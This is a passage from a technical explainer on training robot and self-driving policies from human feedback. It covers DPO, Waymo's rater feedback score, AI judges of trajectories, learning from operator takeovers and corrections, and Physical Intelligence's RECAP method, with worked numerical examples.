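The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each trajectory by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β makes the policy favor higher-scoring trajectories more strongly. If the original policy chooses equally between two folds whose scores differ by 1, the trained policy picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% of the time with β = 0.5, and almost always with β = 0.1.

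The second way, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the score in terms of the policy itself:

*r*(*A*) = β log [π(*A*) / π₀(*A*)] + a constant.

The constant is the same for every trajectory in a scene, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy directly. With *W* for the preferred trajectory and *L* for the rejected one, it is

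−log σ(β log [π(*W*) / π₀(*W*)] − β log [π(*L*) / π₀(*L*)]), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

For example, suppose raters prefer pulling out gently from behind the van to braking hard. The original policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, respectively, and β is 1. At the start, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves both probabilities to 0.3, the difference between the logarithms becomes log 1.5 − log 0.75 = 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.41.

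Lowering both probabilities to 0.1 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on their relative change. The remaining 0.8 would go to manoeuvres nobody had judged. Developers can guard against this by also training on good demonstrations.

DPO also requires the probability of a whole trajectory, so flow-matching models need an approximation or another method.

### Which attempt is better, and in what way?

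*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be hard to judge which of two attempts is better overall. The robot had to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt it might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. Annotators who have to choose one will weigh hygiene against success differently, and the reward model can't infer their reasons from their choices.

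The researchers therefore asked for a separate comparison on each aspect, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. For the toast task, annotators named the aspects themselves. They compared 295 pairs of videos and produced 1,477 judgments under 41 labels. Each judgment took less time than an overall preference, because annotators could make several after watching a pair of videos once.

One reward model learned to score a video on whichever aspect its prompt named. The researchers added these scores to the policy's instructions, much as π0.7 receives episode metadata, and asked for high scores when the robot ran. They avoided the reinforcement learning method common for chatbots because it needs too many attempts on a real robot.

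Across four real tasks, the resulting policy did 38 percentage points better than the next best method. The number of labels probably doesn't explain the gain, since on three of the tasks the researchers collected about as many overall preferences for a comparison policy. The size of the gain is uncertain because each method had only 20 rollouts. The results in simulation were mixed. On a task of arranging objects, separate preferences led to 84% success and overall preferences to 79%, a difference within the margin of error. On another task, the policy learned to place a nut quickly on the right-hand peg, although all the fast demonstrations used the left-hand one.

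### How Waymo's raters score a trajectory

The *WOD-E2E* dataset, which Waymo described in October 2025, applies human ratings to rare driving situations. In a check on 6.4 million miles of driving, Waymo's automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then rejected about 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. The dataset contains 4,021 recordings, and Waymo has published ratings for the 479 in the validation set.

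Raters watch a recording and mark the critical moment, when the problem is visible and the car has begun to respond. A motion model generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Raters pick three, including at least one that represents good driving, and score each from 0 to 10, starting at 10 and deducting points for each kind of fault.

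| Dimension | Example of a fault | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision or near miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Braking suddenly without need | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitating or changing lanes needlessly | 1 |

Waymo treats 6 as the lowest score for a trajectory that is safe and feasible, and the best of the three trajectories in each scene always scores at least 6. The paper doesn't derive this threshold from the deductions, and it doesn't fit them well. A trajectory that reacts late and breaks a law loses 4 points and scores 6. One whose only fault is a collision would lose 2 and score 8, because the written rule allows extra deductions only when several faults occur together. Raters probably score collisions lower in practice, but a rule that every collision must score below 6 would remove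 the doubt.

To evaluate a model, Waymo compares the trajectory it predicts with the three rated ones and calculates a rater feedback score. Around each rated trajectory there is a zone in which a prediction earns the full rating. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second or more, the zone extends 4 metres forwards and backwards and 1 metre to each side after 3 seconds. After 5 seconds, the limits are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. They shrink at lower speeds, to half these values for a car that is almost stationary. Outside the zone, the score is

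rating × 0.1^(*d* − 1),

where *d* is the forward or sideways error divided by its limit, whichever is larger.

Suppose a prediction follows a trajectory rated 9 but is 2 metres behind it after 3 seconds and 9 metres behind after 5. At 3 seconds the error is within the limit, so the prediction scores 9. At 5 seconds *d* = 9/7.2 = 1.25, so the score is 9 × 0.1^0.25, or about 5.1. If the predicted position at 5 seconds is also in the zone of a trajectory rated 6, the prediction scores 6 instead, because the highest score counts. The final score is the average of the scores at the two times, here (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5.

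No prediction can score below 4, so one that exactly matches a trajectory rated 2 still gets a 4. A turn in the wrong direction also gets a 4, as would an excellent manoeuvre far from all three rated trajectories. The score is therefore more useful for identifying good driving that raters have already seen than for distinguishing a good new manoeuvre from a dangerous one.

The rater feedback score still measures something that distance alone does not. Researchers often use the average displacement error, the average distance between the predicted positions and those on one reference trajectory. Across 19 models submitted to Waymo's benchmark, a lower displacement error correlated only weakly with a higher rater feedback score.

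One submitted model, Poutine, used the rater feedback score as its reward in reinforcement learning and scored 7.99. AutoVLA used displacement error as its reward and scored 7.56. Waymo credits the choice of reward for much of the difference, but the two models also had different training data. A model trained on a score is likely to do well on it, so Poutine's higher score is weak evidence of better driving.

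### Preferences from a model instead of a person

In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vision-language model could supply the comparisons. They started with a pretrained model that predicts 12 possible trajectories for the car. For each scene, they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recent camera images, the car's speed and route, and an overhead view of each trajectory. Gemini answered questions about the scene and its risks, then chose the best trajectory. Pairing that choice with each of the other 11 gave 11 comparisons for DPO.

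The table shows the rater feedback score averaged over all 12 predictions, along with the displacement error.

| Fine-tuning | Average rater feedback score | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.08 | 3.11 m |
| Model-generated preferences only | 7.37 | 3.79 m |
| Imitating the top-rated human-chosen trajectory | 7.86 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation plus human preferences | 7.98 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation plus model-generated preferences | 8.07 | 2.88 m |

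Most of the improvement came from imitating the trajectory that human raters had scored highest. Preferences generated by Gemini then added 0.21 points, compared with 0.12 for human preferences. Gemini provided 11 comparisons per scene and the human ratings provided at most 3, so the number of comparisons, rather than better judgment of driving, could explain the difference. Human preferences led to lower displacement error.

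Using DPO alone increased the displacement error. One possible reason, as in the van example, is that the loss fixes the ranking of the judged trajectories but lets the policy shift probability to other trajectories. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO works best when added to imitation.

### Consequences that never happen

Waymo's raters judge trajectories drawn on a recorded scene. They can step through time and see where each trajectory would meet other road users, but those road users always do what they did in the recording. If the car waited in the recording while a cyclist rode past, the cyclist also rides past in the alternative where the car pulls out. A real cyclist might have braked or swerved, and raters have to imagine that. The annotators of the toast videos had an easier job because they watched what the robot had actually done.

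Rao and colleagues replaced raters with a simulator that scores each alternative trajectory for collisions, progress and comfort. This produced 2.61 million acceptable trajectories for about 96,000 scenes, far more than people could rate. However, the other traffic in the simulator still moves as it did in the recording, and a scoring formula can miss things a person would notice.

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, found such cases with an extended version of this formula. The extended version penalises a driver who stays more than half a metre from the centre of the lane for over two seconds, even to pass a stopped vehicle. It agreed with a human annotator on only 41% of 1,166 pairs of trajectories. The researchers had looked for situations that the formula seemed to misjudge, so it probably agrees with human judgement much more often in ordinary traffic.

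### AI judges

Song and colleagues also tested AI models as judges on the same pairs. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A much smaller model they had fine-tuned for the task reached 76%.

Each pair contained the path a human driver had taken and an artificial alternative, and the annotator preferred the human's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs (78%). A judge that recognised the human's path and always chose it would therefore have scored higher than the fine-tuned model. The model wasn't told which path was which, but it may have learned partly to recognise human driving rather than to assess which path suited the situation.

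Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt included rules from the annotator's guideline, GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 82% of the pairs that differed only in how far the car got. Always choosing the human's path would have matched the annotator on 60% of those pairs. Human ratings also depend on instructions. Waymo instructs its raters to deduct a point for overly cautious braking, so a model trained on their scores will learn to brake less.

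The fine-tuned judge changed its answer in 18% of cases when the two trajectories swapped places in the prompt. Developers can catch this by asking in both orders and discarding comparisons where the answers conflict. Errors in the human labels are harder to detect, because one researcher labelled the whole test set alone and removed pairs that seemed too ambiguous, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed. The judge also saw only a single moment, which can lead to mistakes when a traffic light is about to change.

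These were 2025 models. Newer ones may well judge better, but using them still has practical problems. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models often give no preference when two robot attempts look alike, and that every query is expensive. Its method queries the model only about pairs that are informative and easy to tell apart. It reached an average success rate of 88.9% on manipulation tasks, 23.3 points above the alternatives tested. A person may still have to judge the remaining subtle differences, such as how firmly a gripper holds a plate.

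### Riders who want different things

Raters sometimes disagree because they want different things, not because some of them made mistakes. Suppose 60 of 100 riders prefer a car that pulls out briskly from behind the van, and 40 prefer one that waits. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is log(60/40), or about 0.4. If a policy originally did each equally often, training it with β = 0.1 would make it pull out 98% of the time. The 40 riders who consistently preferred waiting would almost never get their way.

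One alternative is to train for a particular style. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a planner on driving that annotators had labelled "aggressive". They found suitable scenes partly by using moments when drivers took over from the car. Five annotators then compared trajectories from the fine-tuned and original planners without knowing which was which. They judged that the version trained by reinforcement learning matched the style at least as well as the original in 75% of cases, and that a version trained by imitation did so in 65%. Because the annotators were judging which trajectory was more aggressive, they might still have preferred to ride in a car driven by the original planner.

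*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tried to learn each person's driving style. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their driving and then drove 20 scenarios in a simulator. The system learned to connect each person's answers with how they drove, so it could also estimate the style of someone it had no driving data for.

To test this, the researchers sorted the drivers into groups by style and checked whether the model's driving fell into the right person's group. It did so on 11 of 12 test routes for each of two drivers from the training data, and on 10 of 12 for each of two new drivers. An earlier method did so on between 3 and 7. Ten evaluators also rated how closely the model's driving resembled each person's, and the averages ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10. These results don't show that people would prefer a car that drives like them. People who drive fast may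 want a calmer ride when they aren't in control, and a simulator can't show what hard braking feels like.

The system also accepts conversational requests such as "I'm in a rush", which can reduce safety. The car successfully completed 67% of its test routes with aggressive instructions and 72% with conservative ones. For one driver, an aggressive instruction lowered the overall driving score in emergency-braking scenes from 95 to 84. This is partly because the training reward allows smaller safety margins for aggressive styles. Wang and colleagues limit these settings and have experts review them, which matters because pedestrians and other drivers share the risk without having chosen the style.

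## Learning from human corrections during operation

A person supervising a robot can correct it during a task as well as rate its attempts. If the gripper is about to close beside a cup handle, they can take the controls, move the gripper to the right place and return control to the robot. The correction provides a better action for training the policy. It also suggests that something the robot did just before was wrong, although the person may have intervened too late or unnecessarily.

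### DAgger and human-gated DAgger

Ross and colleagues, whose analysis showed how errors compound in imitation learning, proposed a remedy in the same paper. They presented it at a conference in 2011 under the name DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Engineers train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. The policy runs, and a computer records the states it reaches.
3. An expert says what they would have done in each of those states.
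4. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

In the earlier example, with *T* = 100 steps and an error rate ε of 0.001, the bound for plain imitation was *T*²ε = 10 mistakes. After enough rounds of DAgger, the expected number of mistakes stays on the order of *uT*ε, where *u* is the most mistakes that one wrong action can cause if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can always limit this to three, DAgger's bound is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3 mistakes. But a dropped glass can spoil every remaining step, which makes *u* as large as *T* and brings the bound back to *T*²ε.

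Step 3 is awkward for a robot arm because the expert would have to supply joint angles for a movement they aren't controlling. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger; Kelly et al., 2019), the person watches the robot, decides when to take over, and steers until the problem is solved. Only the actions they performed are added to the training data. This is much more natural, but DAgger's bound doesn't directly apply because the new data covers only the states in which a person chose to act.

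### The four stretches of an intervention

Suppose a robot that acts 20 times a second is plugging a charger into a phone. It approaches well for 8 seconds, then drifts left and pushes the plug against the casing for 2 seconds. A person takes over for 3 seconds, pulls the plug back and lines it up. The policy then finishes the job in 7 seconds.

| Stretch | Actions | Suitable label | Effect of imitating it like a demonstration |
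|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 160 | Acceptable | Little harm, but the policy mostly learns what it already does |
| The mistake | 40 | Mistake; leave it out or use it as evidence against these actions | The policy learns to push the plug against the casing |
| The recovery | 60 | Good, but starting from an error | The policy may pull back when nothing is wrong |
| Return to the policy | 140 | Acceptable if the plug goes in, otherwise a new mistake | Any second error also counts as good |

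Many systems use a fixed window before the human takeover instead of having someone decide where the mistake begins. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) labels the last 10 actions before a takeover as undesirable. In the charger example, that would cover 10 of the 40 wrong actions and leave the other 30 with the same label as expert demonstrations. A much longer window would also label some of the correct actions before the mistake as undesirable.

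In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) analysed 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm. One model assumed that people's opinion of the motion fell steadily until they took over, and it predicted the moment of takeover with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. A model that assumed their opinion first rose to a peak and then dropped had an error of 1.1 seconds. People's actions after taking over were more useful for inferring their goal. The periods before and after a takeover therefore both contain information, although Wang didn't use the learned scores to train a robot.

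### Late, needless and poor corrections

If the operator in the charger example had taken over after 8.5 seconds, a small sideways movement would have been enough. A correction at 10 seconds also has to include pulling back. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2026) found that policies trained on such late corrections often performed recovery movements in attempts where nothing had gone wrong.

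People also step in when they don't need to. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) cite their earlier finding that people intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot appears more competent. A policy could therefore receive unnecessary corrections as it improves, and treating every takeover as evidence of a mistake would then label good actions as bad.

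Even a necessary correction can be partly arbitrary. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared operators' corrections on a phone-charging task and found that their spread varied about threefold across the arm's seven joints. RECAP, the method used to train π*0.6, treats every correction as good, which saves labelling but also trains the model to copy the arbitrary parts.

### Learning from the rejected actions

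HG-DAgger uses only what the person did. Action preference optimisation, the method of Xia and colleagues, also uses the robot's mistakes. It labels each action as desirable or undesirable and scores it by *r* = log [π(*A*) / π₀(*A*)], where π₀ is the policy before this training. Training then raises

σ(*r* − *z*) for desirable actions and σ(*z* − *r*) for undesirable ones,

where *z* measures how far the policy has drifted from π₀ overall. If *z* is 0 and training halves the probability of a bad action, *r* is −0.69 and the value for that action rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Desirable actions get more weight when the policy's current prediction is far from them, and undesirable ones when it is close.

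The researchers started with OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, and collected 50 supervised episodes for each of four simulated tasks. Average success rose from 40.5% to 48%, while DAgger-style imitation of the same data gave 39%. When they tried DPO with artificial mistakes, made by adding random noise to the policy's actions, success fell to 37%. Real errors seem more instructive than artificial ones. On a real insertion task, success rose from 65% to 85%, but with only 20 trials per method.

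Xia and colleagues avoided pairs of actions because a robot can't return to exactly the same state to try an alternative. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *PreferenceFlow* by using actions that the policy predicts but the robot doesn't carry out. At each moment of a takeover, they pair the person's next 10 actions with the 10 that the policy would have chosen from the same state. A Bradley-Terry model learns to score the person's actions higher.

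The policy stays unchanged. As it turns noise into an action chunk, a program estimates the finished chunk, calculates which small change would raise its score, and adjusts the chunk in that direction. One extra training term limits the size of these adjustments, and a second keeps them near zero around actions from expert demonstrations. At the same guidance strength, leaving out the second term cut the average success rate from 90.5% to 5%, because the adjustments also disturbed movements that needed no correction.

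On four tasks of inserting connectors, such as a USB plug, the unguided policy succeeded in 69% of trials and the guided one in 90.5%. Fine-tuning on the same corrections by imitation, a simpler method, reached 84.5%, or 12 fewer successes in 200 trials than the guided policy. Each of the 50 episodes per task contained only 2 to 5 seconds of human control, or at most about four minutes per task.

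The scoring model may partly learn to recognise human movement instead of good movement. A version that could compare actions across time reached only 77%, and Tang and colleagues suspect it picked up on people's general control style. The method also assumes that the person's action is always better than the policy's, which isn't true when the person takes over needlessly.

### Weighting corrections by their consistency

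BEE treats a correction as a guide to where the action should lie, and holds the policy to it more tightly where people agree. The VLA again stays fixed, and a small network adjusts its proposed actions. This network learns by reinforcement learning, from signals such as an operator pressing a button when the task is complete. A second network learns from the corrections. For each dimension of the action, such as one joint's angle, it predicts the value â that a person would choose and the spread σ of such choices. A penalty grows when

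the average over all dimensions of (*a* − â)² / σ²

exceeds 0.3, where *a* is the adjusted value.

Suppose *a* differs from â by 0.1 for each of two joints, and the spread is 0.1 for the first joint and 0.3 for the second. Their terms are 1 and 0.11, which average 0.56, so the policy has to move closer to the predicted correction. The first joint, which has the smaller spread, counts nine times as much, so reinforcement learning has more freedom to improve the second.

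Across three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE raised the average success rate from 38.8% to 91.2%. The largest gain was in hanging up a snack packet, from 0% to 85%. RLT, a similar method that didn't distinguish between dimensions, averaged 57.5%. On the snack task, operators controlled the robot for 17% of training steps with BEE and 62% with RLT.

A consistent correction can still be wrong. If an operator always tilts the wrist for comfort, BEE will keep the policy close to that tilt. Zhao and colleagues leave training with several operators for future work and warn that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are scarce.

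### Taking over before the error

Jiang and colleagues try to prevent late corrections by showing the operator what the robot is about to do. A headset overlays the next 1.5 seconds of planned gripper movement on the operator's view of the real workspace and updates it every half second. If the path would lead to a mistake, the operator takes over before the robot makes it. The policy keeps making predictions during the takeover, and the operator hands back control once the displayed path looks right. Training pairs each prediction the operator didn't accept with the actions the robot carried out over the same period, and teaches the policy to favour those actions.

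The researchers also tested early and late corrections with both kinds of training. The table shows their results averaged over four tasks, with five correction episodes per task and 25 trials for each result.

| Training method | Late corrections | Two early and three late episodes | Early corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 52% | 40% |
| Favouring them over the rejected predictions | 31% | 12% | 54% |

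Early takeovers and preference training worked well only in combination. Early takeovers hardly helped imitation, and preference training did worse than imitation on late corrections. Plain imitation of mixed early and late corrections came within two points of the best result without needing preference pairs, but preference training did very badly on the same mix, for reasons the paper doesn't explain. The clearest benefit of early takeovers was that policies trained on them made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements.

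The next table compares the four methods with plain imitation of corrections. "Supervised episodes" are those in which a person could take over.

| Test | Original demonstrations | Supervised episodes per task | Starting policy | Imitating corrections | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, four simulated tasks | 300 | 50 | 40.5% | 39.0% | 48.0% |
| Tang and colleagues, four insertion tasks | 50 | 50 | 69.0% | 84.5% | 90.5% |
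| Zhao and colleagues, charging a phone | 200–900 | 90 | 90.0% | 63.3% | 100% |
| Jiang and colleagues, three tasks with X-VLA | 10–30 | 5 | 31.6% | 57.8% | 76.9% |

Imitating corrections helped the policies trained on 50 or fewer demonstrations, but not those trained on 200 or more. The studies differ in many other ways, so this only hints that the number of demonstrations matters. The pattern is plausible because a policy trained on few demonstrations can benefit from almost any new data, while inconsistent corrections can do more harm to a well-trained one. BEE's result also depends on its success signal, which imitation doesn't use.

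### Learning from driver takeovers

Cars with driver-assistance software produce corrections whenever a driver takes over. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Most involved navigation, lane changes or avoiding obstacles. Some drivers reacted late, and others took over when the software's plan was reasonable.

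The driving model plans the next six seconds, ten times a second. If a takeover occurs within those six seconds, the recorded path combines the behaviour that prompted the takeover with the driver's possibly late response. The researchers therefore treat the recorded path as negative evidence at every moment in the six seconds before a takeover, and look for a better one:

1. They collect 134 candidate paths for each moment. These include the model's own plans, random variations on them, the recorded path, and five copies of the driver's correction that start between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier.
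2. A scoring model learns to rank the candidates. In normal driving and after a takeover, it learns to choose the candidate closest to what actually happened. Before a takeover, it learns to give the recorded path a lower score than the alternatives.
3. The best candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target only if it is within the six-second window and scores at least 0.1 higher.
4. The driving model trains on the resulting targets.

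The loss for a path recorded before a takeover is log(1 + e^(*s* − *s̄*)), where *s* is the path's score and *s̄* is a type of average of the alternatives' scores. The loss is 0.69 if *s* equals *s̄* and 0.13 if *s* is 2 points lower.

Starting a correction earlier can produce an impossible path. At 15 metres per second, a swerve that begins 2 seconds sooner begins 30 metres further back, where a kerb may be in the way. The scoring model can select another candidate path instead, and in practice it replaced only about a third of the recorded paths. Replacing the recorded path whenever any candidate scored higher lowered the success rate by about two points.

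Ren and colleagues tested the models in simulations reconstructed from other real takeovers. The original model passed 70.9% of the 587 cases, the model trained by direct imitation of the recordings passed 75.3%, and the one trained with the new method passed 81.6%. In cases where another car cut in, direct imitation did slightly worse than the original model (84.9% against 86.9%), while the new method reached 92.7%. The other traffic in the simulations followed the recording, a weakness these tests share with Waymo's ratings.

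### Corrections in words

A takeover shows what the person did but not why. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the operator also describes the problem, for example by asking the robot to keep a mug upright while placing it. A vision-language model turns the description and the recording into a short program that detects when the rule applies and measures how badly the robot is breaking it. If the program doesn't score the seconds before the takeover as worse than the correction, the model revises it. During later attempts, the robot uses the program to choose among several action chunks proposed by its unchanged policy.

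With three to six corrections per task, real robots completed 61% of the work on average, compared with 35.1% for the next best method. The rules also worked with rearranged objects and in new scenes. They can only describe positions and movements, so they cannot express a correction such as "grip the plate more gently."

*Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents "talk-and-tweak", a method that turns an operator's physical corrections into language commands, so nobody has to speak during training. The operator corrects the arm with a hand controller, and a program adds up the movement along each axis over five steps. If the total along an axis exceeds 1 millimetre, the program writes a matching command. For example, corrections of 0.4 millimetres to the right and 0.1 forwards at each step add up to 2 and 0.5 millimetres, so the command is "move right".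 A second network learns to connect these commands with adjustments to the policy's starting noise.

After 101 minutes of training on the robot, the system succeeded in all 25 trials of each of three tasks with bolts, compared with an average of 86.7% without the second network. Operators could still issue commands to correct the robot during these tests, so the results don't measure how well it works without help. The commands cover only changes of position, not rotation or grip.

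π0.7 can learn from instructions at a higher level. Ai and colleagues describe coaching it through an unfamiliar task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. They can then use the recorded coaching to train a high-level policy that looks at the scene, the task and the previous instructions, and produces the next instruction. The robot can then work through the task without a coach. This teaches the order of the steps without anyone steering the arm, but the policy must already be able to carry out each step.

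### A procedure for interventions

The evidence supports a fairly simple routine for robot operators.

1. **Wait until the policy can do much of the task.** Zhao and colleagues also tested two methods that train a policy from scratch. Operators had to control the robot more than 90% of the time, and neither method achieved a single success. Such a policy needs more demonstrations first.
2. **Agree on when to take over.** Operators should step in at once if the robot is about to do something forbidden, such as touching a person. Otherwise they should act when it is heading for a failure it can't recover from alone, and leave slow or unusual movements that still work. A preview of the planned path makes this easier to judge.
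3. **Hold control until the policy can continue.** The robot should be back in a familiar position, and its next planned movement should look right if the operator can see it. Finishing the whole task by hand would hide whether the policy can resume. Very short takeovers may be useless, since PreferenceFlow needs at least 10 consecutive human actions to make a comparison.
4. **Record both sides.** The log needs the camera images, joint positions and executed actions, with a note of who controlled each one. It should also keep the policy's predictions during the takeover, an anonymous operator code and a short reason for stepping in.
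5. **Label the stretches afterwards.** A reviewer marks where the mistake began, whether the takeover was necessary, whether the correction was good and whether the policy succeeded after regaining control. Early and late takeovers need separate labels, because mixing them can help one training method and ruin another.

The second step has to be different for cars on public roads. Drivers should take over whenever they feel unsafe, even if the software might have handled the situation, so developers have to identify the unnecessary takeovers later.

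## Learning from success and failure labels

A person who corrects a robot has to watch the whole attempt, but labeling it a success or failure takes only a yes or no at the end. However, the label doesn't identify which actions the robot should repeat, because a successful attempt may include a fumble and a failed one may have gone well until the last few seconds.

Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a post introducing the model of that name, gives an example from making espresso. If the robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at a bad angle, it may struggle later to fit it into the machine. The mistake was in the grasp, but the trouble appears only at insertion. Researchers use the term credit assignment for the problem of working out which actions led to an outcome. Physical Intelligence's method for this is RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues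 describe in full in *π*0.6* (2026).

### From one label to a value for every moment

RECAP first converts the label into a reward for each step. Every step before the last earns −1. The last step earns 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. The return at any step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining.

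A value function then learns to predict the return from the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction. It is a separate network with a backbone of 670 million parameters, and it trains on many attempts at once. If half the attempts in scenes like the current one finished after 40 more steps and half after 80, the value is −60. Failures lower the value sharply. For example, if every attempt ends after 60 more steps but one in ten fails, with a penalty of 1,000, the value is 0.9 × (−60) + 0.1 × (−1,060) = −160.

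The size of the penalty therefore decides how much reliability the robot should give up for speed. With a penalty of 1,000, saving 50 steps, which take this robot one second, is worth about as much as avoiding 5 percentage points of failures. (In practice, the program rescales the values for each task to lie between −1 and 0, since a box takes longer than a shirt.)

### The advantage in numbers

The advantage measures whether the robot made better progress than the value function expected. It is the reward collected over the next few steps, plus the value afterwards, minus the value now. If the value is −60 now and −45 after ten steps, the advantage is

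−10 + (−45) − (−60) = +5.

The robot spent ten steps and got 15 steps closer to finishing. If it fumbles instead and the value falls from −60 to −80 over the ten steps, the advantage is −10 + (−80) − (−60) = −30.

| What happens during ten steps | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick, clean grasp | −60 | −45 | +5 |
| Progress at the expected speed | −60 | −50 | 0 |
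| Holding still | −60 | −60 | −10 |
| A fumble | −60 | −80 | −30 |

The clean grasp gets +5 even if the robot drops the shirt a minute later, and the fumble gets −30 even if the robot recovers and succeeds. These numbers don't depend directly on how the attempt ended, because they come from a value function that has learned from other attempts that passed through similar scenes.

This can also prevent the mistake in the earlier shirt example, where a model asked for a success learned to toss because some tosses happened to land well. Careful placement succeeded 80% of the time and tossing 50%. If the penalty for a failure is 100 and time is not penalized, the value before the robot chooses is −35, because 35 of the 100 attempts failed. Once it has chosen, the value is −20 for placing and −50 for tossing, so placing has an advantage of +15 and every toss has −15, including the lucky ones.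 But this works only if the calculation stops while the shirt is still in the air. If it continues until the shirt has landed on the pile, the value after a lucky toss is 0 and the advantage is +35.

It therefore matters how far ahead RECAP looks. In an earlier version of the paper, *π*0.6* (2025), it looks 50 steps (one second) ahead during fine-tuning on a task. During pretraining it uses the rewards up to the end of the episode, because this needs only one prediction from the value function per example. The result is noisier, since a good grasp can then be rated poorly because of a much later accident.

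### A label the policy can read

The policy receives the advantage as a text label instead of a number. If an action's advantage exceeds a threshold, the program adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input, and otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all the actions with these labels, much as π0.7 later trained with quality scores. When the robot runs, the policy is given the positive label. The value function isn't needed at that point, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

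The advantage threshold for a "positive" label need not be zero. The developers generally set it so that about 40% of the actions in new rollouts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts they allowed only about 10%, because good demonstrations had already produced a policy that was reliable but slow. Under this strict threshold, progress at the expected speed would be labeled "negative". The label also discards the size of the advantage, so a brief pause and a dropped shirt can get the same label.

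Human corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators aren't perfect and that taking over can disrupt the task. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it hasn't found, and they rely on the robot's own attempts for finer improvements.

The whole procedure works in rounds:

1. The developers train the value function and then the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks.
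2. They fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the target task, with every action labelled "positive".
3. The robot attempts the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or failure, and may correct some of them along the way.
4. The developers fine-tune the value function on all the data for that task, use it to label the actions, and fine-tune the policy. Then they return to step 3.

In step 4, both models start again from their pretrained checkpoints, the saved versions from step 1, instead of continuing from the previous round. Amin and colleagues found that this prevented the models from drifting over several rounds. A round of fine-tuning took an average of about 200 hours of computing on an H100 GPU, ranging from 20 to 520 depending on the task.

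### What RECAP achieved

People judged each attempt on several criteria, such as how neat a fold was or whether a box was damaged, and the researchers combined these judgments into one success label. The table lists the main conditions for success and the amount of practice data.

| Task | Conditions for success | Attempts without correction | Attempts with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | Folded and stacked in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds | 300 per round | None |
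| Fold varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 | 287 |
| Make a double espresso | All steps finished within 200 seconds, with no critical mistake such as a spill | 414 | 429 |
| Assemble a box | Folded from a flat sheet and stacked within 600 seconds | 600 per round | 360 per round |

Practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on the varied laundry and espresso tasks, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without interruption and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours.

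The T-shirt task gives the clearest evidence for learning from success labels, because it used no corrections. The robot had become nearly as fast as the expert operators, which made it hard for them to correct it usefully. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and throughput rose by 50% over the two rounds. On the box task, throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second, so a developer who had stopped after one round might have concluded that the method didn't work.

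Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with two other ways of using the same T-shirt data. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates each action with a weight of e^(advantage/β), where β controls how strongly the weights differ. With β = 10, the clean grasp in the example would get a weight of 1.65 and the fumble 0.05, so the policy would learn almost nothing from the fumble. AWR succeeded reasonably often but produced slower movements. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, while limiting how far the policy can change. It normally trains on fresh attempts by the current policy, and it needs action probabilities that a flow-matching model can only approximate. To keep training stable, the researchers had to limit the changes so tightly that the policy improved little.

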